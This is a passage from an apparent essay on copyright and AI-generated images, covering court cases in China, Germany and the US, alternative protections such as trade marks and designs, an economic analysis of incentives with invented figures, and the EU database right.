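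Neither party appealed, and the judgment became final. It did not guarantee copyright to everyone in China who prompts an AI. In a later case about a picture of a jewelled cat pendant, the same court rejected a claimant who could not produce records from the time of creation and instead simulated the process afterwards.

A German judge would probably have given Li's list less weight, because terms such as "film texture" and "cool pose" specify a style or a general quality, much like the claimant's "modern" and "minimal" in Munich. Li's staged changes are better evidence. Someone who alters one setting, keeps the rest constant and compares the results learns what the setting does and can use it deliberately. The user still doesn't fix the shape of a face, but has more influence than someone who types a new request and hopes for a better picture.

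Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at an American state fair in 2022. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, and each time the system returned four pictures. He eventually accepted one, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The Office was willing to register his own changes if he excluded the Midjourney image from his claim. When he declined, the Office refused registration, and it upheld the refusal both times he asked it to reconsider.

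Allen's supporters can cite the 624 attempts as evidence of a demanding artist. But Midjourney does not treat prompts as direct instructions, and the Office believes that a user who needs hundreds of attempts to get an acceptable picture does not control what the system draws. The number alone proves neither claim. One would have to know how Allen's instructions changed and which features of the picture resulted from them, but he did not disclose his prompts to the Office and described only their types, such as the overall subject, tone, colours and composition.

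Allen sued in federal court in Colorado and, in August 2025, asked for judgment without a trial. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that he compares his use of AI to the use of a camera. The Office filed its own motion in January 2026. The Artificial Inventor Project's timeline of the case, *Allen v Perlmutter*, still listed no ruling at the end of August. Any ruling may be narrow. American judges review such refusals with deference, and the court could uphold this one simply because Allen would not exclude material from his claim.

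Li's and Allen's cases differ in disclosure as well as national law. Li disclosed his process and a court examined it, while Allen asked the Office to accept the result without seeing his prompts.

### Who has to prove human creativity

The burden of proving creative choices fell on the party who relied on the AI image being a work, which was the claimant in Munich and the defendant in Düsseldorf. D Young & Co therefore advises users to document their prompts, settings and how they selected among results. This is sensible for users who did make creative choices, but the Munich claimant had kept such records, and they showed how much he had left to the system.

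A user who stays silent about using AI may do better. Under the presumption of authorship in the EU's 2004 Enforcement Directive, courts must regard a person whose name appears on a work in the usual manner as its author until someone proves otherwise, and that person may sue for infringement. A novelist, for example, does not have to prove that she wrote her own book.

The presumption settles who the author of a work is, not whether the object is a work. Putting a name under a generated logo does not make it an original creation, and a court that knows an AI system was used will still require creative choices. But the court first has to learn that one was used. If an illustrator signs a generated picture and has a lawyer demand payment from a copyist, the copyist sees only the picture, the name and the letter, and has no access to the illustrator's computer. He may notice a hand with six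 fingers, but current systems seldom make that mistake, and human illustrators sometimes make drawing errors too.

The law thus gives users a reason to hide what the AI system did. A user who admits that a system generated the picture may lose all protection, but if he passes it off as his own drawing, he may in practice get the full copyright term. Allen's application named him as the sole author and did not mention AI. The Office learned that he had used Midjourney through press coverage of his prize, and most pictures never get such coverage.

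A claimant who lies to a court about how he made a work risks prosecution for fraud, and his opponent may demand drafts or layered files that he does not have. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, though a screenshot or an edit may remove some kinds of marking. In the United States, applicants for copyright registration must exclude material they did not create, and a court in New Mexico invalidated a registration in 2023 because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude another person's contribution. Copyright in Europe requires no application, so this check does not exist there. Most disputes also end with a letter and a payment, before a judge considers how the picture was made.

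The public domain may therefore be smaller in practice than the EU rule implies. This also affects the incentive argument, because a firm that can sell AI-generated pictures under an employee's name already gets some of copyright's deterrent effect. Comparisons between protected and unprotected markets will also be inaccurate if many sellers don't disclose whether their pictures are AI-generated.

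### Other ways to protect a logo

The Munich claimant relied on copyright, but a logo is one of the easier things to protect without it.

A trade mark would have been the obvious choice if the claimant had used the logos for a business. Registration requires a sign that distinguishes one firm's goods or services from another's, no matter who or what drew it. An EU trade mark costs €850 for one class of goods or services and lasts ten years, and the owner can renew it indefinitely. With a mark for job notifications, the claimant could have stopped a rival job app from using a confusingly similar handshake and bell, but normally not a school from printing the same picture on a poster about friendship. He would also have had to use the mark, because others can have it revoked after five years without genuine use. The laptop with a law book might have been refused registration for a website about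 legislation, because it does little more than describe the service.

A registered EU design would have covered the logo's appearance, whatever the goods or services. EU design law expressly includes graphic symbols and logos. The design must be new and must make a different overall impression on an informed user from earlier designs, but it need not reflect anyone's personality. Protection lasts up to 25 years in five-year periods and applies even against someone who came up with the same design independently. The basic application costs €350. The claimant could have applied within twelve months of first publishing the logos. The EU's intellectual property office does not check novelty before it registers a design, so a competitor could later have challenged the registration with an earlier logo that looked much the same. The regulation gives the right first to the designer, and legal scholars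 disagree about whether a design that no human devised has one.

He may even have had a three-year design right without applying for one. An unregistered EU design right arises when the owner makes a design public in the EU in a way that the relevant trade could reasonably have become aware of. It protects only against copying, which is what the defendant did. However, a personal website may not be public enough, and neither registered nor unregistered design rights prevent private, non-commercial use.

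Unfair competition law would have been less useful. In Germany, imitating a competitor's product is generally lawful if no exclusive right covers it. It becomes unfair if, for example, the imitator avoidably misleads customers about who made the product or exploits the original's reputation. The product must also have features that customers associate with a particular source. This law could help a company if a rival put its well-known generated mascot on packaging. The two men in Munich would first have had to be competitors, and visitors to the defendant's site would have had to think it was connected to the claimant. Other member states have different rules, because the EU has not harmonised unfair competition law between businesses.

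The claimant's remaining option was a contract. He knew the defendant and told him about the logos in advance, so he could have refused to show them until the defendant signed a promise not to use them, with a fixed penalty for each breach. A court could have enforced that promise without deciding whether the logos were works. A design agency can protect generated drafts in the same way when it presents them to a client. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so it would not have stopped a stranger from copying the logos once the claimant had put them on a public website.

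## The incentive argument, worked through for one illustration

The Munich court refused to reward the claimant's investment in his logos. Supporters of the incentive argument think this is a mistake, because firms may not pay for AI-generated output if competitors are free to copy it. This is a claim about costs, prices and sales, so one can work it through for a single illustration.

### The condition for investing

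Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described the problem for inventions, which he regarded as a form of information. Passing information on costs very little, so once it exists, society does best if everyone can use it free of charge. But then the producer can't recover the cost of producing it. If he tries to sell it, the first buyer can reproduce it and undercut him. A patent or similar right lets the producer charge, but the charge keeps some users away. Arrow observed that private enterprise supports invention through such rights and, "precisely to the extent that it is successful", leaves the information underused. He added that in an ideal socialist economy, the inventor's reward would not depend on what users pay.

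Landes and Posner (1989), in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law*, applied similar reasoning to books, films and songs. They separated the cost of creating a work, which stays the same however many copies the publisher sells, from the cost of making each copy. A work is worth creating for its maker only if

(p − c) × q ≥ F,

where p is the price of a copy, c is the marginal cost (the cost of making one more copy), q is the number of copies the maker expects to sell at that price, and F is the fixed cost of creating the work. Dividing F by (p − c) gives the number of sales needed to break even.

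If anyone may copy the work, competitors eventually bid the price p down to the marginal cost c, and further sales no longer help to pay for F. A maker who foresees this may never start. An exclusive right keeps p above c, but people who would have paid more than c and less than p then go without the work. It also raises later authors' costs, because they borrow from earlier works and have to ask permission, search for conflicts or disguise what they took. Landes and Posner concluded that beyond some point, stronger protection may reduce the number of new works.

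They also listed reasons why makers earn something even without an exclusive right. Copies may be worse than the original, copying takes time and so gives the maker a head start, buyers may agree by contract not to copy, and authors gain reputation as well as royalties. The first reason no longer applies to a picture file on a website, because every copy is perfect, so the head start matters more.

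### One commissioned picture and one generated picture

Suppose a website sells illustrations as downloads for €4 each, and each extra download costs the seller nothing. These figures and those below are invented. A picture that costs €400 to commission needs 100 sales to break even. If an AI system produces a comparable picture for €0.05 and a person spends €15 worth of time choosing it, the total is €15.05, which four sales cover.

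Suppose 150 people would buy either picture at €4, and 20 of them buy it in the first week. At the end of that week, a copier offers the same file for almost nothing. Unless the law stops the copier, the original seller makes no more sales.

| | Commissioned picture | AI-generated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | €400 | €15.05 |
| Sales needed to break even | 100 | 4 |
| Result with an exclusive right (150 sales) | €200 profit | €584.95 profit |
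| Result without one (20 sales) | €320 loss | €64.95 profit |

The exclusive right adds €520 of revenue in both columns, but it changes the decision only in the first. Nobody would commission the €400 picture if they expected someone to copy it after a week, whereas the seller of the generated picture would go ahead with or without the right.

Buyers pay for the right in both cases. Suppose another 200 people would have liked the picture but value it at less than €4, on average at €2. With an exclusive right they go without, and society loses €400 worth of enjoyment that would have cost nothing to provide. This is a reasonable sacrifice for the commissioned picture, which would not exist without the right, but it achieves nothing for the generated picture.

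The result depends on how soon the copier arrives. At 20 sales a week, the seller needs about a day and a half to make four sales, so an automated copier that reposts every new picture within hours could ruin even this low-cost business. Landes and Posner noted, however, that faddish works may need less protection because most of the demand comes before the copies do. Much AI-generated imagery, such as a joke about the day's news, is similarly short-lived.

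The €520 is probably an overestimate for the generated picture. Copyright prevents copying, but a rival could still type a similar request and get a similar lighthouse for another €15.05. A seller who expected all 150 sales could charge 11 cents and cover his costs. Such competition would push the price down from €4 with or without copyright, unless the picture had some quality that other people's prompts did not easily reproduce.

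### Costs that remain when generation is cheap

The table assumes that the seller knows which picture will sell. Usually he doesn't, which makes the case for protection much stronger.

Suppose only one generated picture in 20 finds buyers. The seller spends €301 on 20 pictures. If a copier takes over the sales after a week, the one success brings in €80, and the seller loses €221. With an exclusive right, the success brings in €600, and he earns €299. To break even, he needs about one success in every five pictures without the right, but only one in 39 with it. At any success rate between those two, the pictures would appear only if he had the right, even though each costs only €15.05.

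Landes and Posner saw that copying hurts most in such markets because the copier can wait until he knows which work has succeeded. He then shares in the profits of the successes and pays nothing for the failures. The seller has really paid to learn which picture people want, and this is information in Arrow's sense, because publishing the sales chart gives it away. Arrow thought that large companies could cope with risk by running many small projects, and a seller of generated pictures can do that more easily than almost anyone. Spreading the risk over a thousand pictures steadies his income, but he still loses money if copiers take most of the revenue from each success.

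Finishing and marketing raise the fixed cost in the same way. If a firm spends €2,000 on testing a generated character with customers and advertising it, it needs 504 sales at €4 to break even, about five times as many as for the commissioned illustration. The 5 cents spent on the drawing itself makes little difference to that number. A long film made largely with AI might still cost €3 million in computing, staff and promotion, which would take 750,000 sales at the same price to recover.

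But existing law covers many of the expensive cases. A €3 million film normally has a script, a sequence of scenes and an edit that people created, and EU copyright protects those contributions. Film producers also have a related right that requires no originality. The gap in protection is widest where a firm spends a lot without anyone making creative choices, for example by generating thousands of variants and keeping the one that customers click most. Such firms may well exist, but they are only some of the firms that pay for AI-generated output.

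*Copyleft for Alleviating AIGC Copyright Dilemma* (2024) adds that if the law protects the effort of people who write prompts, more of them will explore what the models can do. Abbott and Rothman (2023), in *Disrupting Creativity*, go further than most supporters of protection. According to Elmahjub's summary in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025), they would treat the AI system as the author and give ownership of the copyright to a person or company, so that the law need not rely on elaborate fictions about who created the work.

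A rule that denies protection also encourages sellers to lie about how their pictures were made. In the example, a seller who passes off a generated picture as hand-drawn can gain up to €520 if the claim deters copiers. If the chance of discovery is one in twenty, the penalty must exceed about €10,000 to make honesty more profitable than lying. Protecting all output would remove this reason to lie, but it would give everyone the €520, including sellers who would have made their pictures anyway. Better labelling might remove part of the incentive to lie without that cost.

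### The case for leaving output free

An AI system needs no incentive, so Elmahjub asks whose behaviour a right would change. He considers the user's contribution to the expression minimal and thinks developers may already have enough incentive from other sources of income. In his view, people who polish AI-generated material do so anyway because clients and professional standards demand it, and copyright in their own edits is the right reward for that work.

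His account of polishing fits a designer with a paying client better than it fits the seller with 20 pictures and one success, because professional pride does not make up for a loss of €221. Elmahjub would reply that the public domain is the starting point and that anyone who wants a new right must first show a clear market failure. Judging by the success rates in the example, a supporter would have to find a market where sellers succeed too rarely to make a living from their head start but often enough to make one from an exclusive right. The additional pictures would also have to be worth more to the public than the lost access.

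He also worries about quantity, and the arithmetic supports this concern. A firm that skips the selection stage could generate 300,000 pictures for €15,000. If each one came with an exclusive right, the firm could store them and wait for someone to publish something similar. Landes and Posner foresaw this behaviour when they explained why copyright should not cover ideas. If ideas were cheap to produce and the law protected them, people would rush to claim as many as possible and hold them in the hope that a later author would pay. In 1989 this didn't happen with expression because writing out a whole novel or painting a whole picture took too much work, but generative AI has removed much of that work.

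Copyright's defence of independent creation would give the later artist only limited help. According to Landes and Posner, judges deciding whether a defendant copied an earlier work require less proof of access to it when the two works are more alike. That works tolerably well for novels, which are hardly ever alike by chance. But two people who give similar prompts to the same model may get similar pictures without knowing of each other, and *Copyleft for Alleviating AIGC Copyright Dilemma* warns that users might avoid AI in their work for fear of infringing a stranger's right.

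A weaker right, such as one lasting only a few years, would reduce these problems. Elmahjub opposes even that, because people would still have to find out who owns what and he expects a "digital landfill" of pictures with unclear status. This objection seems too strong for a right that covers only exact copies and lasts a year. Such a right would give the seller in the example nearly all of his €600 and leave anyone free to generate a similar lighthouse. However, courts would still have to decide who made which picture first, and most holders would have invested no more than a few cents.

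Elmahjub rejects the argument, made by some people, that protecting AI output would help pay the artists whose works were used for training. He says the money would go to the wrong person, the user of the AI system. If the user can charge €4 for a picture, he does not have to share any of it with the illustrators whose drawings the developer used. A levy or licence fee on training would pay them more directly.

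### What each investor would gain

The model developer has by far the largest fixed cost, since it pays for computers, researchers and data before it sells anything. It recovers this cost through subscriptions and usage fees. When someone copies a picture from a website, the developer loses at most the 5 cents that the copier would otherwise have paid to generate his own. A right in the output would therefore help the developer mainly by making its customers willing to pay more. A customer who sells pictures might pay more, but one who wants an image for a birthday card has no use for the right to sue people who copy it. If the developer itself owned the output, it could charge for the tool and again for the use of the picture, but this would probably drive customers to a competitor with more generous terms.

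Many users lose nothing when others copy their pictures. A harbour festival that generates a poster for €15.05 wants visitors, and the poster attracts just as many after a school in another country copies the picture. Even without copyright, the festival will pay for the poster whenever it is worth more than €15.05 to it. The incentive argument applies to users who sell copies or need a picture that nobody else has. A trade mark or design right may already give these users what they need, as it could have done for the Munich logos.

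Some evidence suggests that buyers value exclusivity. According to Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI and Copyright: A Dynamic Perspective*, Li, Cheah and Kim found that prices for AI art projects on large freelancing platforms fell by about 32% after an American district court ruled that such art could not be copyrighted. Even a large fall in price, however, may leave the supply of cheap output almost unchanged. If the €4 in the example fell by 32% to €2.72, the generated picture would need six sales instead of four to break even, so a seller who expects 20 would still make a profit. The commissioned picture would need 148 sales instead of 100.

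The publisher's position is closest to the one Landes and Posner described. Suppose a small press publishes a picture book with AI-generated text and images. It spends €5,000 on editing, layout and advertising, and earns €4 per copy after printing and distribution, so it needs 1,250 sales to break even. A rival who reprints the book saves most of the €5,000 and benefits from the advertising, so an exclusive right would help the press considerably. The press can get part of such a right by hiring a person to write the text or arrange the images creatively, as in *Zarya of the Dawn*. It can also rely on its name, its sales contacts and the quality of its printing, as many publishers of Jane Austen do without any exclusive right in her novels. But those publishers already know that people want to read Austen, whereas the press is risking its money on an untested book. The EU protects one investment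 of this kind, in databases, without requiring an author, and experience with that right is a better guide than theory to what a similar right for AI output would do.

### How protection of output interacts with payment for training

Yang, a professor of operations management, and Zhang, a legal scholar, built a model of generative AI and copyright in which a regulator first chooses how strongly to protect AI output and how much an AI company must pay for the human works it trains on. The protection of AI output relative to human work is φ (phi), where φ = 1 means equal treatment. The lowest possible φ is above zero because creators can earn something without copyright. The fee per item of training material is f.

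The model has two periods. In the first, creators decide how to work. In the second, the AI company may train a better system on older material and on human works from the first period, and creators decide again. Every creator can make one piece of content per period and has a skill x between 0 and 1. A piece is either good, in which case consumers value it at 1, or worthless. Creators choose the option with the highest expected payoff:

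- working by hand: βx − cH
- using AI: φβ[λX + (1 − λ)x] − cA − p
- making nothing: 0

Here β is the share of a good work's value that full copyright lets the creator collect, and cH and cA are the costs of working by hand and with AI. X is the quality of the AI system, p is its price, and λ measures how much the result depends on the system rather than the user's skill. If a creator sells her work for training, the fee increases her payoff from working by hand.

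The most skilled creators work by hand, those in the middle use AI, and the least skilled make nothing, though some of these groups may be empty. Stronger protection moves the boundaries between the groups. The table below applies the formulas to the first period, using values from Yang and Zhang's charts (cH = 0.3, cA = 0.05, β and λ both 0.6, X = 0.4), with free training and a free AI tool. The percentages are rounded.

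| Protection of AI output (φ) | Make nothing | Use AI | Work by hand | Good works per 100 creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 46% | 44% | 52 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 74% | 26% | 51 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 44 |

Without an AI tool, half of the creators would work by hand and produce about 38 good works per 100 creators. AI therefore increases the supply of good works at every level of protection, but it does so least under full protection, which draws the most skilled creators to a tool that saves them effort but makes their work worse. With a better system (X = 0.8), the number of good works is about 68 at both φ = 0.3 and φ = 1, and full protection is better because people spend less effort producing them. Yang and Zhang prove more generally that stronger protection raises total welfare in the first period if the first AI system is good enough, at least when old training material is plentiful.

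The outcome in the second period depends on how much training material is left. If old material is abundant, the company does not need new human works. Free training then gives the best AI system and the highest welfare at every level of protection, and creators' total income rises with φ. Consumers may be worse off, since creators keep more of the value of each work.

If old material has run out, the rules on training and on protecting AI output affect each other. The company can improve its system only with new human works, and strong protection of AI output gives people less reason to make them. At φ = 1 in the table, nobody works by hand, so free training leaves the company with nothing to train on. A training fee can fix this by paying skilled people to keep drawing, but if it is too high, the company stops buying and creators earn nothing from it. In Yang and Zhang's simulations, a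 moderate fee works best. They also find that free training helps when protection of AI output is weak and does harm when it is strong. A country that allows free training should therefore be wary of protecting AI output as well.

The best level of protection, φ, depends mostly on what the regulator wants. When training material is scarce, a regulator who cares only about consumers chooses the lowest φ, while one who cares about total welfare or AI quality prefers a considerably higher level. Yang and Zhang expect the EU to be more concerned with consumers than the United States or China. If they are right, their model supports the European rule. But if the EU gave the profits of creators and AI companies as much weight as consumers' interests, it would have a reason to offer some protection.

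The assumptions in Yang and Zhang's model make protection look more useful than it probably is. In the model, stronger protection lets AI users keep more of each work's value, a good work earns the same amount however many others are on the market, and earlier works never make later ones more expensive to create. This leaves out the rival who generates his own lighthouse for €15.05 and the stockpile of 300,000 pictures. Consumers also can't generate pictures for themselves, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Yang and Zhang also assume that people can tell AI-generated work from human work, and point to labelling laws in China and California. Their support for a low φ where consumers come first is therefore more convincing than their support for a high one elsewhere.

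Two models from 2026 also raise doubts about the fee. Yang and Zhang assume that the regulator sets it and that AI companies compete. *Market Design for AI* (2026) instead considers a dominant AI company that bargains with creators, and finds that the company pays them too little and accepts lower quality to raise its profit. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), a platform sells both human and AI-generated content and has to share its AI revenue with the creators. It therefore raises the price of the human content, and some buyers switch to AI. The switch increases total surplus, but the buyers who switch keep none of it, because the platform charges them exactly what the AI content is worth to them. A fee meant to keep people drawing may leave them with fewer customers, even if they earn more from each picture or from the shared revenue.

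How much this matters depends on whether AI systems get worse when they learn from their own output, which researchers call model collapse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) shows that without collapse, replacing human work with AI benefits society by the difference in cost, which would be €384.95 for the two illustrations. If collapse is strong and people would have done this kind of work well without AI, society ends up with a mixture of human and AI work and is always worse off than if AI had never arrived. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, describes the same danger for content platforms, where AI-generated posts may displace human ones and contaminate the material future systems learn from. A right that encourages more AI output would add to that damage only in fields where collapse occurs.

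### Whether the rule protects human illustrators

People who want to protect human artists disagree about which copyright rule would do that. Some expect firms to prefer human artists if only human work comes with copyright. Others fear that the same rule would flood the market with free substitutes.

A firm that needs one picture can choose between the commissioned illustration for €400 and the generated one for €15.05. If the two look equally good, the firm will hire the illustrator only if exclusivity is worth more than €384.95 to it. A toy company that plans to print a character on a million boxes may well value it that much. A blogger who needs a picture to put above an article won't, and will generate one under either rule. If the law protected AI output too, the toy company could also get exclusivity with the cheaper picture. Denying protection therefore helps illustrators, but only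 with customers who value exclusivity highly.

In this example, a free substitute harms the illustrator little more than a cheap one does. Without copyright, the blogger can copy somebody else's generated lighthouse for nothing, and with it he can still generate his own for €15.05. The illustrator, who charges €400, loses him as a customer either way. The low cost of generation hurts her, and the lack of copyright lowers the price of the alternative by at most another €15.05. The difference is larger for expensive productions. A generated film that cost €3 million and that anyone may show for nothing is a serious competitor for a film made by people. But if copying makes such films unprofitable, fewer will be made, and it is hard to say in general which effect is greater.

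Studies of artists confirm that AI competes with them. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) examined a large platform for anime- and manga-style art after the launch of an image generator. Illustrators who did not adopt AI as a main tool posted significantly less, and their pictures received fewer bookmarks. Comic artists suffered less because their pictures have to match in style from panel to panel. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, reports that AI increased sales on a popular image platform while driving out human creators. Neither study shows what would have happened if copyright had protected the AI images.

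Copyright in the illustrators' own work gives them limited protection against such competition. Liang and Lu (2026) explain in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* that copyright generally does not cover style, and that an AI system can imitate an artist's style without copying any particular picture. They propose that an output should infringe if the system could not have produced it without that artist's work in its training material. This would strengthen the illustrator's claim against the imitation, whereas a right in AI output would benefit whoever generated it.

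Yang and Zhang find that protection raises creators' income, but this can mislead here because they count everyone who sells AI-generated content as a creator. In the table, no one works by hand under full protection. If policymakers want to support people who draw, the number still drawing by hand is a better measure than the whole group's income, and that number falls as protection of AI output rises.

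Firms can also get exclusivity for less than the price of a full commission. The toy company could generate a character and pay an illustrator €100 to redraw its face and clothes. It would then have copyright in the redrawn parts, for €115.05 in total. The illustrator would get some work, but for only a quarter of the original fee, and a competitor could still use whatever she left unchanged.

Her advantage shrinks further if the toy company can't tell whether a picture is hand-drawn. A dishonest supplier can then generate one, charge €200 for it as his own drawing and keep €184.95. The honest illustrator, who charges €400, loses the commission, and the company has paid for exclusivity that it may lose once a copier's lawyer asks to see the sketches.

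## The EU database right: protecting investment without an author

In 1996 the European Union put the incentive argument into practice with *Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases*, which gave an exclusive right to anyone who invests enough in a database, even if nobody made a creative choice. Sganga (2023), in *Sui Generis Protection of Non-creative Databases*, calls this sui generis right a worldwide novelty and the most challenged provision of the directive. Members of the US Congress introduced several bills for a similar right, but none passed. Europe's three decades of experience with a right that rewards investment alone can therefore be compared with the experience of the United States, which has no such right.

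The directive grew out of the difference between Britain's labour-and-skill test for copyright and the continental demand for originality. British firms were strong producers of databases, and the drafters suspected that Britain's more generous test had helped. They also wanted Europe to catch up with the United States, which then produced 56% of commercial CD-ROM titles, compared with Europe's 15%, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018). The directive adopted the stricter continental standard for copyright in databases and created the new right for databases that did not meet it.

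### What the right covers

A database is a systematically arranged collection of independent items that users can access one by one. Collections of court judgments, job advertisements and telephone numbers qualify. The right protects a database only if its maker has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. Obtaining means finding and collecting the items, verifying means checking their accuracy, and presenting means arranging them for users.

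The right belongs to the person or company that took the initiative and the financial risk, not to a subcontractor who typed in the entries. It requires no registration, as with copyright. Unlike copyright, it is available only to people and companies based in the EU or in a country that offers Europeans an equivalent right, so an American company cannot normally claim it.

Courts have required rather little for an investment to count as "substantial". Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted €4,000, and a court in Rome accepted the work of entering 4,000 records and making them consistent.

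The maker can stop others from copying or publishing the whole database or a substantial part of it. National courts have set the threshold for a substantial part anywhere between 20% and 50% of the contents. Others may take smaller extracts, unless they do it so systematically that the extracts add up to a substantial part. A competitor may also build the same database from scratch, because the right covers the maker's collection and not the facts in it.

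Since 2021, the maker has also had to show that the copying threatens the investment, a requirement that follows the incentive argument more closely than most rules in European intellectual property law. In CV-Online Latvia v Melons, a search engine had indexed a site with job advertisements. Lewis Silkin's *Database battle between job ad websites* (2021) explains that the Court of Justice regarded this as extraction and re-utilisation on its face, but also required the site's owner to show that the search engine threatened the owner's chance of recovering what it had spent.

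The right lasts 15 years from the start of the year after the maker completes the database, so a database finished in 2026 is protected until the end of 2041. But a substantial new investment starts a new term. If the maker overhauls the database in 2040, the new version is protected until the end of 2055. A company that updates its data every day may never lose the right, and users' groups object to this.

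### Money spent on creating data

The British Horseracing Board, which governed racing in Britain, spent about £4 million a year maintaining a database of horses, owners and upcoming races. The bookmaker William Hill published some of this information on its betting website, and the Board sued.

In *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2004), the Court of Justice held that investment in "obtaining" contents means money spent on seeking out and collecting existing independent materials, not on creating them. The Board drew up the list of horses running in each race itself rather than getting it from someone else, so the money it spent on doing so did not count. SCL's *Court of Appeal Cuts Back the Legal Protection for Databases* adds that the checks the Board made before entering a horse for a race did not count either, since they were part of drawing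 up the list.

The Court also found that William Hill had not taken a substantial part, although the information was vital to the racing industry. Whether a part is substantial depends on how much the maker invested in collecting it, not on how valuable it is. *British Horse Racing Board v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2005) records that when the dispute returned to England, each side told the Court of Appeal that it had won. The Court of Appeal decided for William Hill.

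On the same day as the horseracing judgment, the Court of Justice ruled in three similar cases about football fixture lists. The leagues later claimed copyright instead and lost in Football Dataco.

The distinction makes economic sense for fixture lists. A football league has to decide who plays whom to hold a season, so it doesn't need an exclusive right as an incentive. It is also the only possible source of the list, and a right over the data would have let it control who could offer bets on the matches. According to the 2018 evaluation, leagues have kept producing fixture lists without the right. Sports organisations still want legislators to reverse the rule, and the gambling industry wants to keep it.

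In other cases it is harder to tell whether data is obtained or created. In 2013 the Court of Appeal in London held that people who record goals and fouls during a match are obtaining data, because a goal exists whether or not anyone writes it down. Austria's Supreme Court took a similar view of match results, whereas representatives of German sport said they could not claim the right in such data. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave the right to the operator of a motorway toll system for its records of lorry traffic. The terminals had recorded actual journeys, and the court also counted the software that processed the records as part of the investment. But the operator needed those records for billing and would presumably have kept them without the right.

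### A library of generated pictures

A single AI-generated picture is not a database, so the right would not have helped the man with the three logos in Munich. It could matter to a firm that sells access to thousands of pictures. Suppose a European company generates 20,000 illustrations and builds a searchable library from them. The amounts in the table are invented, and the last column shows the most likely result under the horseracing judgment.

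| Spending | Amount | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the pictures | €1,000 | No, this is creation |
| Discarding faulty pictures as they appear | €6,000 | Probably not, for the same reason as the Board's checks |
| Sorting and captioning the pictures and building the search page | €12,000 | Probably, as presentation |
| Checking the captions later | €3,000 | Probably, as verification |

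The company could point to €15,000 of relevant investment, far above the €4,000 that was enough in Germany. Its accounts would need to separate this investment from the cost of generating the pictures, because the Court requires an investment independent of creating the contents. The company could then stop a rival from copying the whole library, even though no picture in it has an author.

If an AI system sorts and captions the pictures for €200, most of the relevant investment disappears, and the database right may no longer apply. A firm that only stockpiles 300,000 generated pictures would have no relevant investment, because it spends all its money on creating them. The database right is therefore less open to abuse than a rule that protected every generated picture.

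The database right also does little for the sellers with the best case for protection, those who have one success among many failures. A copier takes only the successful picture, which is an insubstantial part of the seller's library even if it brings in all the revenue.

A gallery company that collected the same 20,000 generated pictures from other people could qualify more easily, because it would have sought out existing materials and the cost of finding them counts as investment. The 2018 evaluation makes the same distinction for electricity data, where a hydroelectric company would probably have no right in its own figures but a firm that gathers figures from many such companies would. A property website can likewise stop wholesale copying of its advertisements even if chatbots wrote half of them.

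Some scholars would count more of the spending on AI as qualifying investment. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment for the Review of the Database Directive* (2022) cites Guido Noto La Diega, who thinks that investment in algorithms that make large volumes of unstructured data usable may qualify. Daniel Gervais disagrees, arguing that what a machine produces by analysing big data is generated, not obtained or collected. A Hamburg appeal court held in 2017 that spending on the means of producing a database's items is not an investment in obtaining them, which would exclude a subscription to an image generator.

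Both scholars can be right about different products. Suppose a legal publisher has an AI system read 50,000 judgments and record the damages awarded in each. The awards existed beforehand, so this resembles the lorry journeys, and an editor who compares the entries with the judgments is verifying them. If the system also writes a summary of each judgment, the information is obtained but the wording is new, and a court would have to divide the cost of the process between obtaining the information and creating the wording. An invented picture of a lighthouse is easier to classify, because the Court requires existing materials and the picture did not exist until the system drew it, even if one could argue that the user found it among the pictures the model could produce.

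Legislators could extend the right to cover investment in creating data. According to the 2022 study, judges would then no longer have to distinguish creating data from obtaining it, and database makers might publish more data if they did not have to rely on secrecy. The objection is that most firms produce machine-generated data even without this protection and are often its only source. The concern about sole sources is weaker for AI-generated pictures, because a rival can generate its own.

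A company without the database right can still restrict its customers by contract, and this may even give it more control over them than the right would. In a case brought by the airline Ryanair, the Court of Justice held in 2015 that the directive's guarantees for users do not apply to databases that neither copyright nor the database right protects. The owner of such a database may therefore forbid its customers to copy even small extracts, if national law allows.

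### The exclusion for connected products

The EU has since removed one kind of machine-generated data from the database right. Article 43 of the Data Act, a 2023 regulation that has applied since September 2025, excludes data obtained from or generated by a connected product or related service within the regulation's scope. Connected products include cars, thermostats and factory machines that record and transmit data about their use or surroundings. The Data Act gives users of these products access to the data, which manufacturers might otherwise have used the database right to block.

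The 2022 study recommended excluding machine-generated data from the database right, partly because firms may need no further incentive to produce it. A carmaker, for example, installs sensors to sell and maintain cars. In the Commission's 2017 consultation, 43% of respondents called the right inappropriate for automatically collected or machine-generated data, and 23% called it appropriate.

An image generator on a website is not a connected product, so the exclusion does not apply to the picture library. A lawyer for the library could argue that legislators excluded one kind of machine output and left the rest under the ordinary rules. A copier's lawyer could answer that the reasoning behind the exclusion applies equally to any output that firms would produce anyway. The library's argument is the better reading of the law. The copier's argument is a reason for legislators to extend the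 exclusion, though it assumes that firms would produce picture libraries without the database right, as they do car data.

### Counting databases in 1998, 2004 and 2013

The directive required the Commission to examine how the right was working, particularly whether it interfered with competition. According to IViR's *Database right case-law collection*, the first report was due by the end of 2001 but did not appear until December 2005.

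The European Commission's *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005) examines whether the database right led Europe to produce more databases. Nobody registers databases, so the Commission used the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial catalogue that had tracked the industry since the 1970s, and surveyed European database companies. The number of EU databases in the directory rose from 3,092 in 1998 to 4,085 in 2001, then fell back to 3,095 in 2004. Europe's share of the directory fell from 33% to 24% between 2002 and 2004, while the American share rose from 62% to 72%. The Commission concluded that the right had "no proven impact" on the production of databases.

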